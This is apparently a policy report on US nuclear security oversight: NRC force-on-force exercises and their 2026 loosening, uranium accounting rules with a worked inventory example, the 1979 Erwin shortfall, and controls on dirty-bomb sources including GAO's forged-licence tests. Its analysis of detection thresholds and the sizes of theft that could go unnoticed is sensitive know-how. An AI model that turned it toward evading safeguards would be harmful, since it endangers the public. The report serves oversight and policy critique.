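| November 2004 | Three | None |
| 2014 | Two | One |
| January 2026 | One | One, with closer observation |
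| After the current three-year cycle | None | One |

The NRC had been preparing the January 2026 step since 2018, well before Executive Order 14300. That year the commissioners asked for a plan to replace one of the two NRC-run exercises with a closer look at one of the licensee's own, and they approved the plan in May 2024.

### Results since the redesign

The NRC reports its results to Congress every year. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 18 force-on-force inspections for 2025, one of them at a fuel plant. These included 33 exercises, of which the NRC judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. Another three exercises were cancelled. The NRC put further details in a non-public enclosure.

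About 6 percent of the exercises were therefore ineffective. The share of sites with an ineffective exercise was 6 percent if both ineffective exercises were at the same site and 11 percent if they were at different sites. This fits Lyman's estimate that five to ten percent of plants still fail each year.

Plants have almost certainly improved since the 1990s, when nearly half failed their tests. They have more guards and better barriers, and they face tougher mock attackers than the old threat standard described. Lyman, who has reason to play down the improvement, agrees it is significant.

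But the two rates are not directly comparable. The older one is based on plants and the newer one on exercises, and the NRC has since defined several categories of result. Guards and managers also get more practice when inspectors come every three years, but that practice helps them in a real attack only if the attack resembles an exercise.

The label given to a result also matters, because a count of failures alone might have missed a site where GAO thought the defence was "at best questionable". In each of three mock attacks there, some or all of the attackers entered the protected area, and in two they reached their targets. But it was unclear whether guards had already "killed" those attackers on the way. The NRC concluded that it could not validate the site's strategy in those two exercises, and decided to return.

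The visit still improved security at the site. The NRC made the licensee install more security equipment immediately, and its inspectors stayed until that was done. This was the site that spent another $37 million over the following six months. On the return visit, the NRC concluded that the site had defended itself adequately. GAO also read reports on nine force-on-force inspections and found that four of the inspections had identified something to correct.

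Twenty years later, the exercises still reveal problems. The NRC reported in 2026 that its inspectors continued to find deficiencies, including ineffective exercises, at plants that had already been through several inspections. It acknowledged that some weaknesses do not show up in security plans or other documents. For example, inspectors have seen guards move in ways that put them at risk of being shot by their own side.

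### What the exercises miss

Unlike a real attack, a mock attack comes with advance warning. The NRC told GAO that it gave sites 8 to 12 weeks' notice of an inspection. The plant needs some warning to bring in extra guards and make sure nobody gets hurt. But the NRC also followed the same schedule of day and night attacks in all the exercises GAO watched, and the attackers usually struck soon after the agreed period began, so an alert guard could guess roughly when to expect them. NRC officials replied that attackers sometimes waited longer.

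Guards could also pick up clues about the plan. Before one exercise, a plant employee checking the site for safety made gestures that may have shown guards which targets the attackers would try to reach that evening. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers taking up positions inside the protected area before the exercise started. Many people also knew the scenario in advance. They had signed promises not to disclose it, but each extra person made a leak more likely.

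GAO did not establish that any guard had used this information, but it was right to be concerned, because the exercises mainly test how guards respond to an attack they have not planned for. The NRC changed its procedures for the safety walks and told inspectors to watch for signs that guards knew too much about the planned attack.

The licensee chooses and trains the referees, and their experience also varied. One site used people with security experience. Another used volunteers from its workforce who had no background in security, and the NRC decided that their lack of training was one reason those exercises ended without a clear result.

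A strong outer defence can also hide a weak inner one. An exercise ends when the guards stop the attack, so if they stop it near the fence, the NRC learns nothing about the guards posted around the reactor. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the companies that would face the harder test, sensibly suggested letting the attackers go on to challenge each layer of defence. NRC officials thought the idea worth considering, but said they would first have to work out how to do it.

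#### Who plays the attackers

When the NRC relaunched the programme, it asked the industry to create a trained team of mock attackers from guards at many plants. The industry chose the security company Wackenhut to supply the team. Wackenhut also guarded about half the country's nuclear plants, so its attackers would often be testing its own guards. In September 2004 GAO told Congress that this raised questions about the team's independence. It also noted that the Department of Energy had accused the company of cheating in earlier exercises.

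A mock attacker can spoil a test without breaking any rule by moving a little slowly or choosing a predictable route. Congress added the conflict-of-interest clause in 2005 to address this, but did not require the attackers to come from outside the industry.

The mock attackers still come from the industry. In early 2026 the Nuclear Energy Institute managed one team, and two power companies, Entergy and NextEra, managed another. The commissioners decided in 2019 to let licensees create more teams with the staff's approval. The NRC calls the attackers independent, and its inspectors and advisers from the military's Special Operations Command check how well the attackers prepare. This oversight probably prevents an obviously weak attack, but it cannot remove the conflict of interest, because the companies that manage the attackers also own plants and have to pay when an attack exposes a weakness.

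#### The guards at Peach Bottom

Even a perfectly fair exercise would give little evidence of how guards behave when nobody is testing them. In 2007, a colleague's video, rather than an NRC inspection, exposed the inattentive guards at Peach Bottom.

A scheduled exercise could hardly have caught guards sleeping, because everyone taking part knows that an attack is coming within hours and stays awake. To catch a sleeping guard, the NRC needs unannounced visits at night or colleagues who are willing to report him. The Peach Bottom case shows that a plant could have a serious problem that neither an inspection nor a mock attack would reveal, though a single plant does not show that sleeping was common.

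### The decision to let licensees run the exercises

In July 2025, two months after Executive Order 14300, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to stop running exercises at operating plants and let licensees run them instead. In March, the institute had proposed only that licensees write the scenarios and the NRC approve them.

Contrary to what the industry wanted, the NRC's staff asked the commissioners in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (3 February 2026) to go back to two NRC-run exercises during a single visit and drop the observation of a licensee's exercise. They argued that a single mock attack may end quickly, involve few of the guards, or test only one route into the plant. If something goes wrong with that exercise, inspectors may have to come back. Some in the industry called the proposal a step backwards because it would increase oversight,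 although others liked the idea of one visit instead of two.

The staff wanted to give licensees more influence. The NRC would choose the target sets, the directions of attack and the features of the threat standard to test. The licensee could then write the detailed scenario, subject to the NRC's approval. The staff expected most or all plants to accept the offer.

The commissioners accepted the bigger role for licensees in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum dated 2 April. For the current three-year cycle, which began in January 2026, they kept the number of NRC-run exercises at one per inspection, and the NRC will also observe one run by the licensee. After this cycle, the NRC will run none of its own and will observe a single licensee-run exercise. The staff must send the commissioners a plan for the change by June 2028.

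The staff had not offered this option, and the memorandum does not explain why the commissioners chose it or record how each of them voted. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the reactor office, told Nuclear News that involving licensees would make the scenarios more realistic because they know their plants better than the NRC does. He also said that the NRC would still pick the target and would "never" hand over all control.

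A licensee's security manager knows which door sticks and which camera has a poor view, and a real attacker with help from an insider might know too. That knowledge would improve the test only if he used it to help the mock attackers. But he would have to explain a bad result to his employer and might have to ask for millions of dollars to fix it.

The safeguards against this conflict of interest have been a separate team of attackers, standard laser equipment supplied by the NRC, and scenarios the NRC wrote. The NRC says none of these apply when it observes a licensee's exercise. Unless the staff build replacements into their plan, an NRC inspector will watch a company test itself with its own attackers, equipment and scenario.

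The equipment is also a practical problem. In 2018 the industry said it preferred the NRC's equipment, and in 2019 the staff found that licensees' own laser gear varied too much in safety and capability to use in NRC-run exercises. The commissioners have now told the staff to work with people outside the agency on any unintended consequences or burdens of giving up the NRC's equipment and the separate attackers.

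#### Is it legal?

Lyman calls the decision "legally dubious" because the 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations. The law requires the evaluations to include force-on-force exercises, but it does not explicitly require the NRC to run them. The NRC could therefore argue that an inspector who watches an exercise and then judges the plant's security is conducting an evaluation.

The requirement to reduce conflicts of interest is harder to satisfy. The law gives the NRC discretion here, but the agency would have to explain why it no longer needs any of the protections it has used for two decades. Its lawyers had no legal objection to the staff's February paper, but that paper proposed keeping the NRC in charge of both exercises, so we can infer little about whether they would defend the commissioners' version.

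#### No more winners and losers

The commissioners also approved the staff's proposal to stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective. A plant that fails to protect a target set will no longer receive a formal finding for that alone. It will still have to record and correct its weaknesses, and the NRC will check some of the corrections during ordinary inspections.

The staff argued the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and continual disputes over scenarios. They also thought it unfair to penalise a plant for a result that pauses and simulations might have distorted. Groom hopes both sides will now focus on learning.

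This could help, because a company that faces no penalty for losing has less reason to arrange an easy exercise, and its guards might try tactics they would not risk in a graded test. But the penalty was already the mildest the NRC had. After a poor result, the company still has to pay to fix the plant, which costs more than the penalty did, so it is still tempted to make the exercise easy.

The change will also deprive the public of its best measure of plant security. The staff said the NRC would have to alter its annual report to Congress because it would no longer formally judge outcomes. The report will stop including figures like those for 2025, and Congress will find it harder to tell whether plant security is getting worse under the new system.

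The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if they see "significant declines or adverse trends" in performance. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing the decline, and the NRC will have fewer exercises to watch and no common scale for comparing them.

#### Limits on the attackers

The staff told the commissioners about two more changes, which did not need their approval. They plan to evaluate an industry-developed scoring system that would limit how many features of the threat standard a single scenario can combine. It would resemble one the Department of Energy uses. The staff also plan to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow openings in a security boundary.

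Exercises with fewer complications may well be more realistic, since terrorists are unlikely to bring everything in the threat standard at once. The staff worried about creating a "perception" that exercises do not test the full standard. Any one simplified exercise would in fact not test all of it. That matters less if the NRC tests different features each time, but it will soon observe only one exercise at each plant every three years.

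Narrow openings, such as drains and ducts, are a bigger concern because an attacker could use one even if the route is hard to simulate. If an exercise cannot simulate such an attack properly, there is little point in continuing to stage it, since the result may be worthless. The staff say that other inspections will look for these routes, but that means relying more on inspections the NRC is also cutting.

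#### The savings

The staff estimated that ordinary and force-on-force security inspections together take 287 hours a year at each plant site, and that their proposals would reduce this to between 149 and 170. Much of the saving comes from the force-on-force inspection, which now takes 393 hours every three years. The staff's version, with two exercises, would take 144 hours if the licensee wrote the scenarios or 208 if the NRC did.

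Across a little over 50 sites, the force-on-force change would save the NRC roughly 3,300 to 4,500 inspection hours a year, or the work of about two full-time inspectors. This estimate leaves out travel, preparation and equipment, and the NRC put its dollar estimates in a non-public enclosure. Licensees may save more, because an exercise takes many of their guards and managers away from other work. Still, judging by these figures, the staff could probably have achieved most of the available savings in inspectors' time while keeping the NRC in charge.

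The other cuts affect routine inspections. The commissioners agreed to replace eight of the 11 security inspection procedures with two new ones, and to inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two. Resident inspectors, who are based at the plants, will check daily security operations once a year. Lyman objects that they are overworked and have no specialised security training. The staff say that limited training will be enough, and security specialists from the NRC's regional offices will still visit annually.

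The NRC staff warned that inspectors might miss violations in lower-risk areas, and that cybersecurity problems could go unnoticed for longer unless the licensee found them. The new inspection programme took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the NRC's *Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

### Fewer drills for guards

Under current regulations, guards who would respond to an attack take part in four drills and one force-on-force exercise a year, which their employer runs separately from the NRC's own mock attacks. In June 2026 the NRC proposed requiring only two drills a year and one exercise every three years for each guard, as part of its wider plan to loosen plant security rules.

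A good guard with ten years' experience may not need to repeat the same drill every three months, and drills take guards away from their posts or require overtime. But guards leave and plants change, and under the new schedule a recruit might wait almost three years for a first full exercise. A plant could hold fewer exercises and still give every guard a turn.

The NRC should have considered this proposal together with the April decision. A company that runs its own test needs experienced controllers, convincing attackers and managers who can recognise a bad performance, and people learn those skills through exercises. The staff have until June 2028 to plan the transition, but the NRC hopes to finish the new security rule by January 2027. The NRC could therefore cut back on exercises before it knows how much practice the new system requires.

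## Accounting for bomb-usable material

Guards and mock attacks deal with people who break into a plant, but an employee could carry uranium out a little at a time. To catch that kind of theft, the NRC requires fuel plants to measure their special nuclear material, record every movement of it, and check regularly that what they hold matches their records.

NUMEC's records were so poor that investigators could not tell whether its missing uranium had been stolen or lost as waste. Better records would have helped, but even excellent records leave some doubt because nobody can measure uranium perfectly.

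### The Category I threshold

The strictest rules apply to Category I material. A plant has that much if it holds a "formula quantity", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Subpart A* sets at 5,000 grams or more, calculated as follows:

grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts only if the uranium containing it is enriched to 20 percent or more. Plutonium and uranium-233 count more heavily because a bomb needs less of them.

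Suppose a plant holds 3,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 900 grams of plutonium. The plutonium counts as 2,250 grams, so the total is 5,250 grams. The Category I threshold is 5,000 grams on this scale, or five "formula kilograms," so the plant is in Category I, although neither material alone would have put it there.

### A worked balance

A Category I fuel plant has to take a physical inventory at least every six months. Its staff calculate the "book inventory" by taking the amount they had at the previous inventory, adding what came in, and subtracting what went out as product or waste. They then measure what is actually there. The "inventory difference" is the book inventory minus the measured inventory, so a positive figure means some material seems to be missing.

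The plant also estimates the standard error of the inventory difference, which is roughly how far the difference would typically be from zero because of measurement error alone. The balance below uses invented numbers for a plant that handles only highly enriched uranium.

| Invented example | Kilograms of uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 300.0 |
| Received | 500.0 |
| Shipped or discarded | 520.0 |
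| Book inventory (300 + 500 − 520) | 280.0 |
| Measured inventory | 278.8 |
| Inventory difference (280.0 − 278.8) | 1.2 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.5 |

The current alarm limits are in part 74 of title 10, which eCFR's *Nuclear material control and accounting for strategic special nuclear material* reproduces as of August 2026. Under the limit on measurement quality, the plant must investigate and report a standard error of 0.1 percent or more of its "active inventory". The rule defines this as the sum of the opening inventory, additions, removals and closing inventory, excluding any value that appears more than once from the same measurement. If no values are excluded here, the active inventory is about 1,600 kilograms and the limit is 1.6 kilograms. The plant's standard error of 0.5 kilograms is well below that.

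The other limit concerns the missing material. The plant must investigate and report an inventory difference that exceeds both three standard errors and 300 grams of uranium-235 (or 200 grams of plutonium or uranium-233). In this example, three standard errors are 1.5 kilograms, so the plant has no duty to report its difference of 1.2 kilograms, even though that is four times 300 grams.

### What an inventory can miss

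The NRC could set a tighter limit, but the plant would get many more false alarms. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, an apparent loss of more than three standard errors occurs about once in 740 inventories, while a loss of more than one standard error appears about once in six. Managers who had to stop production for a false alarm every few years would probably stop taking alarms seriously.

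With the limit at three standard errors, a thief who took 1.5 kilograms from the invented plant would have an even chance of escaping notice at the next inventory. The theft would have to reach about 2.3 kilograms for the plant to have a 95 percent chance of noticing it. The plant's standard error is well below the permitted 1.6 kilograms. If it were just under that figure, the loss would have to reach about 7.4 kilograms for the same chance of detection, well above the Category I threshold. The permitted error is a percentage, so it grows with the amount of material a plant handles.

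A thief who takes material slowly is harder to catch. If he took one kilogram every six months from the plant with the smaller error, each inventory would have about a 16 percent chance of raising an alarm. After five inventories he would have five kilograms and about a two in five chance of never having set off an alarm.

Adding up the results would expose a thief more reliably, because random errors tend to cancel out while thefts accumulate. If the errors are independent, a total of five kilograms over five inventories would be more than four standard errors from zero. Yet part 74 requires a plant to compare an inventory difference with earlier ones only if that difference, or its standard error, exceeds a limit. The NRC would do better to require the comparison every time, since it takes little work once the plant has the figures.

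Some measurement errors accumulate as results are added together. If a scale always reads slightly high, the accumulated error can look like a slow theft or hide one. The rules therefore require plants to test their instruments against national standards and correct for known biases.

### Faster checks

An inventory every six months is also slow to reveal a theft. The plant has 45 days from the start of the count to work out the result, so a thief might have had the material for more than seven months by then.

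Since 1987 part 74 has required several quicker checks. For material in process, the plant divides its operations into units and compares what goes into each with what comes out. This comparison must have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a sudden loss of five formula kilograms, within three working days for the forms a thief could use most directly in a bomb and within seven days for other Category I material. Some material, such as very dilute scrap, is exempt. The plant must also look for suspicious patterns over time in each unit's results, which gives it some chance of detecting a thief who takes small amounts over a long period.

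Sealed containers are easier to control because staff can check that each one is present and its seal is intact. Staff check a random sample large enough to give a 99 percent chance of detecting missing items that add up to five formula kilograms across the plant. The deadline for detection is 30 days for the most directly usable items in a vault, and three working days for most such items elsewhere in the area that holds the material.

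If a test suggests a sudden loss of more than five formula kilograms, the plant has to tell the NRC within 24 hours that it is investigating. It must suspend the affected operations unless stopping would make the alarm harder to resolve. A continuous process can run for up to 24 hours while staff look for mistakes in the records.

The system must also be able to detect falsified records, whether the falsification is by a single employee or by collusion between someone in accounting and someone with responsibilities in both accounting and physical security. The accounting staff must be independent of production, whose managers lose money whenever the plant stops. These requirements are among the better features of the rules because they guard against theft by trusted employees.

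### The Erwin shortfall of 1979

The NRC's hardest test in accounting for bomb-usable material came at Erwin, Tennessee, before these faster checks existed. Nuclear Fuel Services has made fuel there since 1959, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Fuel Services*. In 1979 the company was a subsidiary of Getty Oil and supplied highly enriched uranium for the Navy's reactor programme, shipping it as a powder to United Nuclear in Connecticut and Babcock & Wilcox in Virginia.

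In June, the company's materials manager warned the NRC that the inventory difference of 7 May had exceeded its "limit of error", the margin then used to allow for measurement error (Hensley 1979). The next accounting period, from 18 June to 14 August, was chaotic. The plant's workers had been on strike since April, and salaried staff were running the production lines in 12-hour shifts. The workers returned on 5 August, shut the plant down, cleaned it out and took the inventory.

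The company asked for 11 extra days to report the result because it had more scrap than usual to process, and the NRC gave it four. On Monday 17 September the company reported a large shortfall. The plant stopped production and prepared to count everything again.

The transcripts that the NRC released do not give the size of the shortfall. In *Commission Determination Regarding Public Disclosure Under the Government in the Sunshine Act* (Chilk, 1979), the commission's secretary listed about 15 lines that he was withholding from one of them. But the staff mentioned that the plant's licence set a shutdown limit of 9 kilograms, and the shortfall was evidently larger. They put the expected measurement uncertainty at around 3 to 5 kilograms. The shutdown limit was nearly twice today's Category I threshold, so a thief could have taken a Category I quantity without triggering a shutdown.

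#### Numbers nobody could explain

NRC's *Briefing on NFS-Erwin* (1979), the transcript of a closed meeting two days after the company's report, shows how little the agency understood the plant's accounts. For three years the inventory difference had swung between apparent losses and apparent gains. James Partlow, who oversaw material accounting, said his staff had never found out why, although they had built a statistical model that predicted the swings quite well from the amount of material in the plant.

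The model gave some reassurance, since a thief would have little reason to match thefts to the plant's workload. But Partlow also showed the commissioners a chart of the running total, which looked like a steady line with swings around it. He could not rule out that a similar amount was going unaccounted for in every period, as would happen with either a slow theft or a biased measurement.

Earlier records were even worse. The company overstated how much uranium it was discarding as waste until an NRC task force visited in late 1975 or early 1976. The overstatement made the book inventory too low, so the plant seemed to gain uranium. This false gain could have hidden a real loss. Robert Burnett, the head of safeguards, later recalled discrepancies of 31 kilograms in 1974 and 14 in 1975.

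Uranium stuck in the equipment was an obvious explanation for the new shortfall. The company measured this "holdup" at 1,300 points every two months, and the amount had stayed steady, though Partlow admitted that the company might be missing some points. He thought somebody might have hidden uranium inside the plant to embarrass the company, so inspectors planned to search lockers and hallways with radiation detectors.

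#### Calling the FBI

By 27 September the inspectors had found no mistake in the records and only one very small anomaly in the physical security. Aerial surveys had picked up some hot spots, but the staff thought these came from less enriched uranium that had been there since the 1960s. The commissioners then had to decide whether to call the FBI before the new inventory, which would take about a month. The FBI was reluctant to come without some sign of a crime.

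NRC's *Discussion of NFS-Erwin* (1979) records a disagreement among the staff. Victor Stello, who ran the inspection office, wanted to bring in the FBI at once because he was not confident enough that the uranium was still on the site. Burnett and Morris Howard, another inspection official, were more hesitant because they had found nothing to suggest that the material had left the plant. Burnett also thought a second inventory would give the NRC a stronger reason to ask for the FBI's help.

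Commissioner John Ahearne compared the two possible mistakes. If the NRC called the FBI and the uranium was still in the plant, the agency would be embarrassed and would have to admit that this had long been "a very sloppily run operation". If it did not call and somebody had stolen the uranium, the agency might lose the chance to recover it. The commissioners agreed to call in the FBI.

Ahearne's argument was right, and it applied equally on the day the company reported the shortfall. Burnett pointed out that any theft could already be at least 100 days old. The plant took inventories every two months, more often than the rules now require, but it lacked the quick tests the NRC needed to learn within days whether a large amount had gone missing and from which part of the process.

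#### The restart and the Navy

The commissioners held another closed meeting about Erwin on 16 January 1980. The plant restarted that year under an amended licence that changed the limits on its inventory differences. On 8 September it reported another inventory difference, and the NRC sent a special inspection team. O'Reilly (1980), the agency's regional director, wrote to the company that the inspectors had found several weaknesses but no violations. That finding is only partly reassuring, because an operator can comply with its licence without knowing where its uranium is.

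The Navy's need for fuel probably influenced the restart, because a long closure would have cut off the powder that two other naval suppliers received from Erwin. The documents give some support for this, but they mostly concern a hearing on the licence change. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had requested the hearing, and the NRC refused to hold it in full. In July 1980 the NRC changed its rules so that it could avoid formal hearings on military matters. One reason it gave was that hearing delays should not hinder the country's military functions.

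Commissioner Gilinsky dissented. In his statement, reprinted in NRDC's *Comments of Natural Resources Defense Council, on Reconsideration of 10 C.F.R. §2.700a* (1981), he contrasted the NRC's treatment of Erwin with how it would have treated a commercial facility's licence. He had chaired the meetings on the shortfall, so his view deserves weight. But in the released transcript of 27 September, nobody mentioned the Navy's fuel supply while deciding whether to call the FBI. The record shows that military need affected the hearing, but does not show how far it affected the new limits.

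The NRC did make the figures more public. According to its *Licensed Fuel Facility Status Report* (1984), it was committed to publishing fuel plants' inventory differences periodically, after reviewing them and finishing any investigation. Outsiders can then notice a plant that keeps losing material, though in a case like Erwin's they would have to wait for the investigation to end.

### GAO's 2007 comparison

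The Erwin and Lynchburg plants were still the NRC's two Category I fuel licensees when GAO compared their protection with that of the Department of Energy's sites. GAO sent Congress a classified report in February 2007 and released a short unclassified summary, *Nuclear Security* (2007), in September. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained in *GAO Report* that the two agencies had taken six months to agree on the summary's release. The Erwin plant had also spilled highly enriched uranium in March 2006, which the public learned of only a year later.

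GAO found that the agencies had different design basis threats for similar weapons-grade material. This was a change from 2000, when the NRC tightened its requirements on the ground that commercial sites should protect such material as well as the department did. Both agencies toughened their threat standards after September 11, but by different amounts. The summary did not give the size of the gap. The watchdog group claimed in an opinion piece in The Hill, *U.S. Nuclear Sites Lack Security, GAO Confirms*, that the two private plants prepared for about half as many attackers, armed with far less lethal weapons.

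GAO gave three reasons for the difference. First, the department relied heavily on the *Postulated Threat*, a secret 2003 assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency and other bodies, which the NRC had helped prepare but thought did not apply to commercial sites. Second, the NRC kept to its usual practice of considering only threats that private guards could reasonably face. Third, since September 11 the two agencies had not fully shared classified information about how somebody might misuse the material.

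The private guards also had less legal power than those at the department's sites, which could acquire fully automatic weapons and had clearer authority to use deadly force. The NRC was still writing regulations under a 2005 law to allow its licensees heavier weapons. The department also had better computer models and mock attacks for finding weaknesses.

GAO recommended a common threat standard for all sites with Category I material, and both agencies refused. NRC Chairman Dale Klein argued in a letter to Congress (NRC, 2007) that the sites held different amounts and forms of material, some more attractive to a thief than others, and that protection should fit the possible consequences at each site. He added that the *Postulated Threat* itself warned against using it as the only basis for changing a security programme.

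Klein was right that stealing a finished weapon part is worse than stealing the same weight of uranium in a form that needs a lot of chemical processing. But the agencies could have used a common description of the attackers and varied the required defences by the type of material. His argument also does not justify the limit based on private guards, because that limit has nothing to do with how useful the uranium would be in a bomb. If a likely group of thieves is too strong for private guards, the government needs to supply the missing protection or move the material.

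The agencies did more to carry out GAO's other recommendations. They agreed to cooperate on computer models and mock attacks, and Klein reported that officials from the NRC, the Energy Department and the Defense Department had watched one another's exercises. He also said both private plants had received greater powers from their state governments. The NRC had expected to issue its weapons regulations within one to two years, but did not publish the final rule until March 2023.

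### International inspections

Domestic accounting is meant to detect theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, also uses accounts to check that governments are not diverting civilian material to weapons. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States has no treaty duty to accept these inspections, but it volunteered to open its civilian sites, except those with direct national security significance. The IAEA chooses a few sites to inspect from a list of eligible ones.

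The NRC requires its licensees to cooperate. Under part 75 of its regulations, a selected plant has to provide information and reports and let the inspectors in. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating records* requires the plant to keep data on changes in its material, instrument calibration, and measurement errors, and to describe how it carries out each physical inventory. An American plant can therefore use much of the same bookkeeping for both purposes.

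These inspections add little protection against theft in the United States, because they cover few sites and the exception excludes the Navy's fuel. Their value is mainly diplomatic, since other countries are more willing to accept inspectors if American companies have to accept them too. Two of the NRC's deregulatory proposals for 2026, including one on very small reactors, would also affect Part 75, according to a schedule from the Health Physics Society (HPS).

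### The 2026 proposals and new reactor fuels

The NRC's security proposal of June 2026 also covers drills at Category I fuel plants and the protection of Category II material. Drills at Category I plants deserve particular care because a thief who leaves with enough uranium for a bomb has already succeeded, whereas the crew at a power plant may still be able to cool the reactor if the guards fail.

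Category II is the level below, with lighter requirements that date from 1979. For uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, it covers more than 1 kilogram but less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235, according to NRC's table of the categories. For uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, it starts at 10 kilograms and has no upper limit.

The missing upper limit mattered little while commercial power reactors used fuel enriched to about 5 percent or less. It matters more for high-assay low-enriched uranium, which can be enriched to just under 20 percent. A plant with 5 kilograms of uranium-235 enriched to 20 percent falls into Category I, while a plant with 500 kilograms enriched to 19.75 percent stays in Category II. A bomb-maker would need much more of the second material, but a large fuel plant might have enough.

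The accounting limits also scale with a plant's size. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a Category II plant had to report a standard error above 0.125 percent of its active inventory. For a plant with an active inventory of 10,000 kilograms of uranium-235, that would allow an error of up to 12.5 kilograms, and the alarm threshold for missing material could be as high as 37.5 kilograms.

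The NRC is right to propose stronger protection for these fuels before companies build large plants, but protection alone would not solve the accounting problem. For plants this large, the NRC would also need a limit based on how much material a bomb requires, not only on a percentage of what the plant handles.

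## Controlling radioactive sources that could be used in a dirty bomb

A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. It produces no nuclear explosion, so its maker does not need the uranium and plutonium that nuclear fuel plants must account for. It can use other radioactive materials, which are far more common. Hospitals, universities and industrial companies use them in sealed capsules, called "sources", to treat cancer, irradiate donated blood, sterilise instruments and find flaws in welds.

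The explosives in a dirty bomb could kill people nearby, but according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), Homeland Security officials who assess the risk think the radiation is unlikely to directly cause any casualties. They expect most of the harm to come from contamination, which could keep people out of their homes and businesses for a long time, and someone would have to pay for the clean-up. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, estimated in 2017 and 2018 that one bomb could cause $24 billion to $30 billion in damage and economic losses. GAO found in 2019 that the evacuation could cause hundreds of deaths.

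An accident in Seattle in May 2019 gives these estimates some support. A subcontractor for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that helps hospitals secure or replace such devices, breached a source at the Harborview Medical Center. About 1.25 curies of caesium-137 escaped (a curie is a unit of radioactivity), too little to be covered by the NRC's special security rules. The building stayed closed for almost two years, more than 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move, and the total cost was $156 million. The accident shows that even a small release can be very expensive, although a leak inside one building is a poor model of an explosion in a city.

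### Who licenses the sources

The NRC shares this work with the states. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a state can take over the licensing and inspection of most radioactive materials if the NRC finds its programme adequate and compatible with the federal one. By April 2026, 40 "agreement states" had done so. They license about 780 of the roughly 960 organisations that hold the most dangerous sources, and the NRC licenses the rest, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026).

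Regulators sort radioactive sources into five categories, based on the smallest amount of material that could permanently injure a person who handled it or was close to it. These categories are separate from the Category I to III scale for material usable in a nuclear bomb.

| Category | Multiple of the amount that can cause permanent injury | Main security controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Part 37, national tracking, and a licence check with the regulator before a sale |
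| 2 | 10 to just under 1,000 | The same, with some lighter duties |
| 3 | 1 to just under 10 | Ordinary safety rules, under which the holder must lock the source up or watch it |
| 4 and 5 | Less than 1 | Ordinary safety rules |

The scale is based on injury at close range, so it is only a rough guide to how much a dirty bomb would cost. Because the scale also has sharp boundaries, somebody can separately buy several category 3 sources that together contain a category 2 amount and face only the category 3 checks.

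### What Part 37 demands

After September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered holders of the most dangerous radioactive sources to secure them better. In March 2013 it combined those orders into a general rule, 10 CFR Part 37, which covers category 1 and 2 quantities of 16 radioactive materials.

A licensee must investigate the background of anyone who can reach the material unescorted, including fingerprints and an FBI criminal record check, and repeat the investigation every ten years. The licensee must keep the material in a security zone, monitor the zone continuously, and respond if somebody enters without permission. It must immediately detect any attempt to remove category 1 material, and confirm every week that its category 2 material is still there. Part 37 does not require armed guards, so the licensee depends on the local police. It must contact them at least once a year so that they know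 the site and have agreed how they would respond.

The NRC leaves much of the detail to licensees. In 2012 GAO asked the NRC to tell hospitals exactly how to use cameras and alarms, but the NRC refused because it preferred to set the required result.

The NRC also runs the National Source Tracking System. Since 2009, licensees have had to report to it by the end of the next business day whenever they make, ship, receive or dispose of a category 1 or 2 source. Anyone selling such a source must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or through an online system.

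Insiders are a particular concern because they already have access. In April 2019 a technician in Arizona stole three radiography devices from his workplace. He meant to release the radioactive material at a nearby mall, according to a court filing, but police arrested him after a two-hour standoff. The NRC calls such cases rare. Its officials counted 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk material between 1990 and 2022, or about one a year, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022).

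### Three undercover tests

GAO has tested three times whether somebody with no legitimate business could get hold of radioactive material.

In 2007, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented a company and obtained a genuine NRC licence for it. They altered the licence and used it to get sellers to agree to supply a dangerous quantity of radioactive material. The NRC carried out all three of GAO's recommendations on its licensing process, but GAO later found that it had not carried out one of them effectively.

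The second test, which GAO reported in 2016, used three invented companies. The investigators obtained a genuine licence for one and altered it. Sellers then agreed to supply enough category 3 material to add up to a category 2 quantity. GAO wanted the NRC to track category 3 sources and put every category 3 licence in its central database. Until then, under GAO's proposal, sellers would have to check each buyer's licence with the regulator. GAO also wanted inspectors to visit unknown applicants and review their security before a licence was granted.

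The NRC's staff agreed only about the visits. In 2017 they recommended against the other measures because they thought the risk did not justify the cost. The NRC updated its guidance on visits in January 2019, and GAO accepted this as sufficient. In December 2021 the commissioners overruled the staff on one point and told them to draft a rule requiring sellers to verify category 3 licences.

By then GAO was running its third test, in which investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one. They sent copies to two American sellers, each of which shipped a category 3 quantity. The investigators refused both deliveries, so the material never left the control of the sellers or the shipper.

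GAO recommended that the NRC require licence checks immediately and make its licences harder to forge. The NRC agreed that both problems needed attention but wanted to address them in a rule it was already drafting, which it did not expect to finish before the end of 2023. It could have issued an order at once, as it did for power plants after 2001, but its officials told GAO that a dirty bomb made with category 3 material would not do enough harm to justify an order.

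GAO made only two purchases in the last test, too few to estimate how many sellers would have accepted the forged licence. But it is worrying that investigators at least partly succeeded in all three tests, over 15 years in which the NRC repeatedly changed its procedures.

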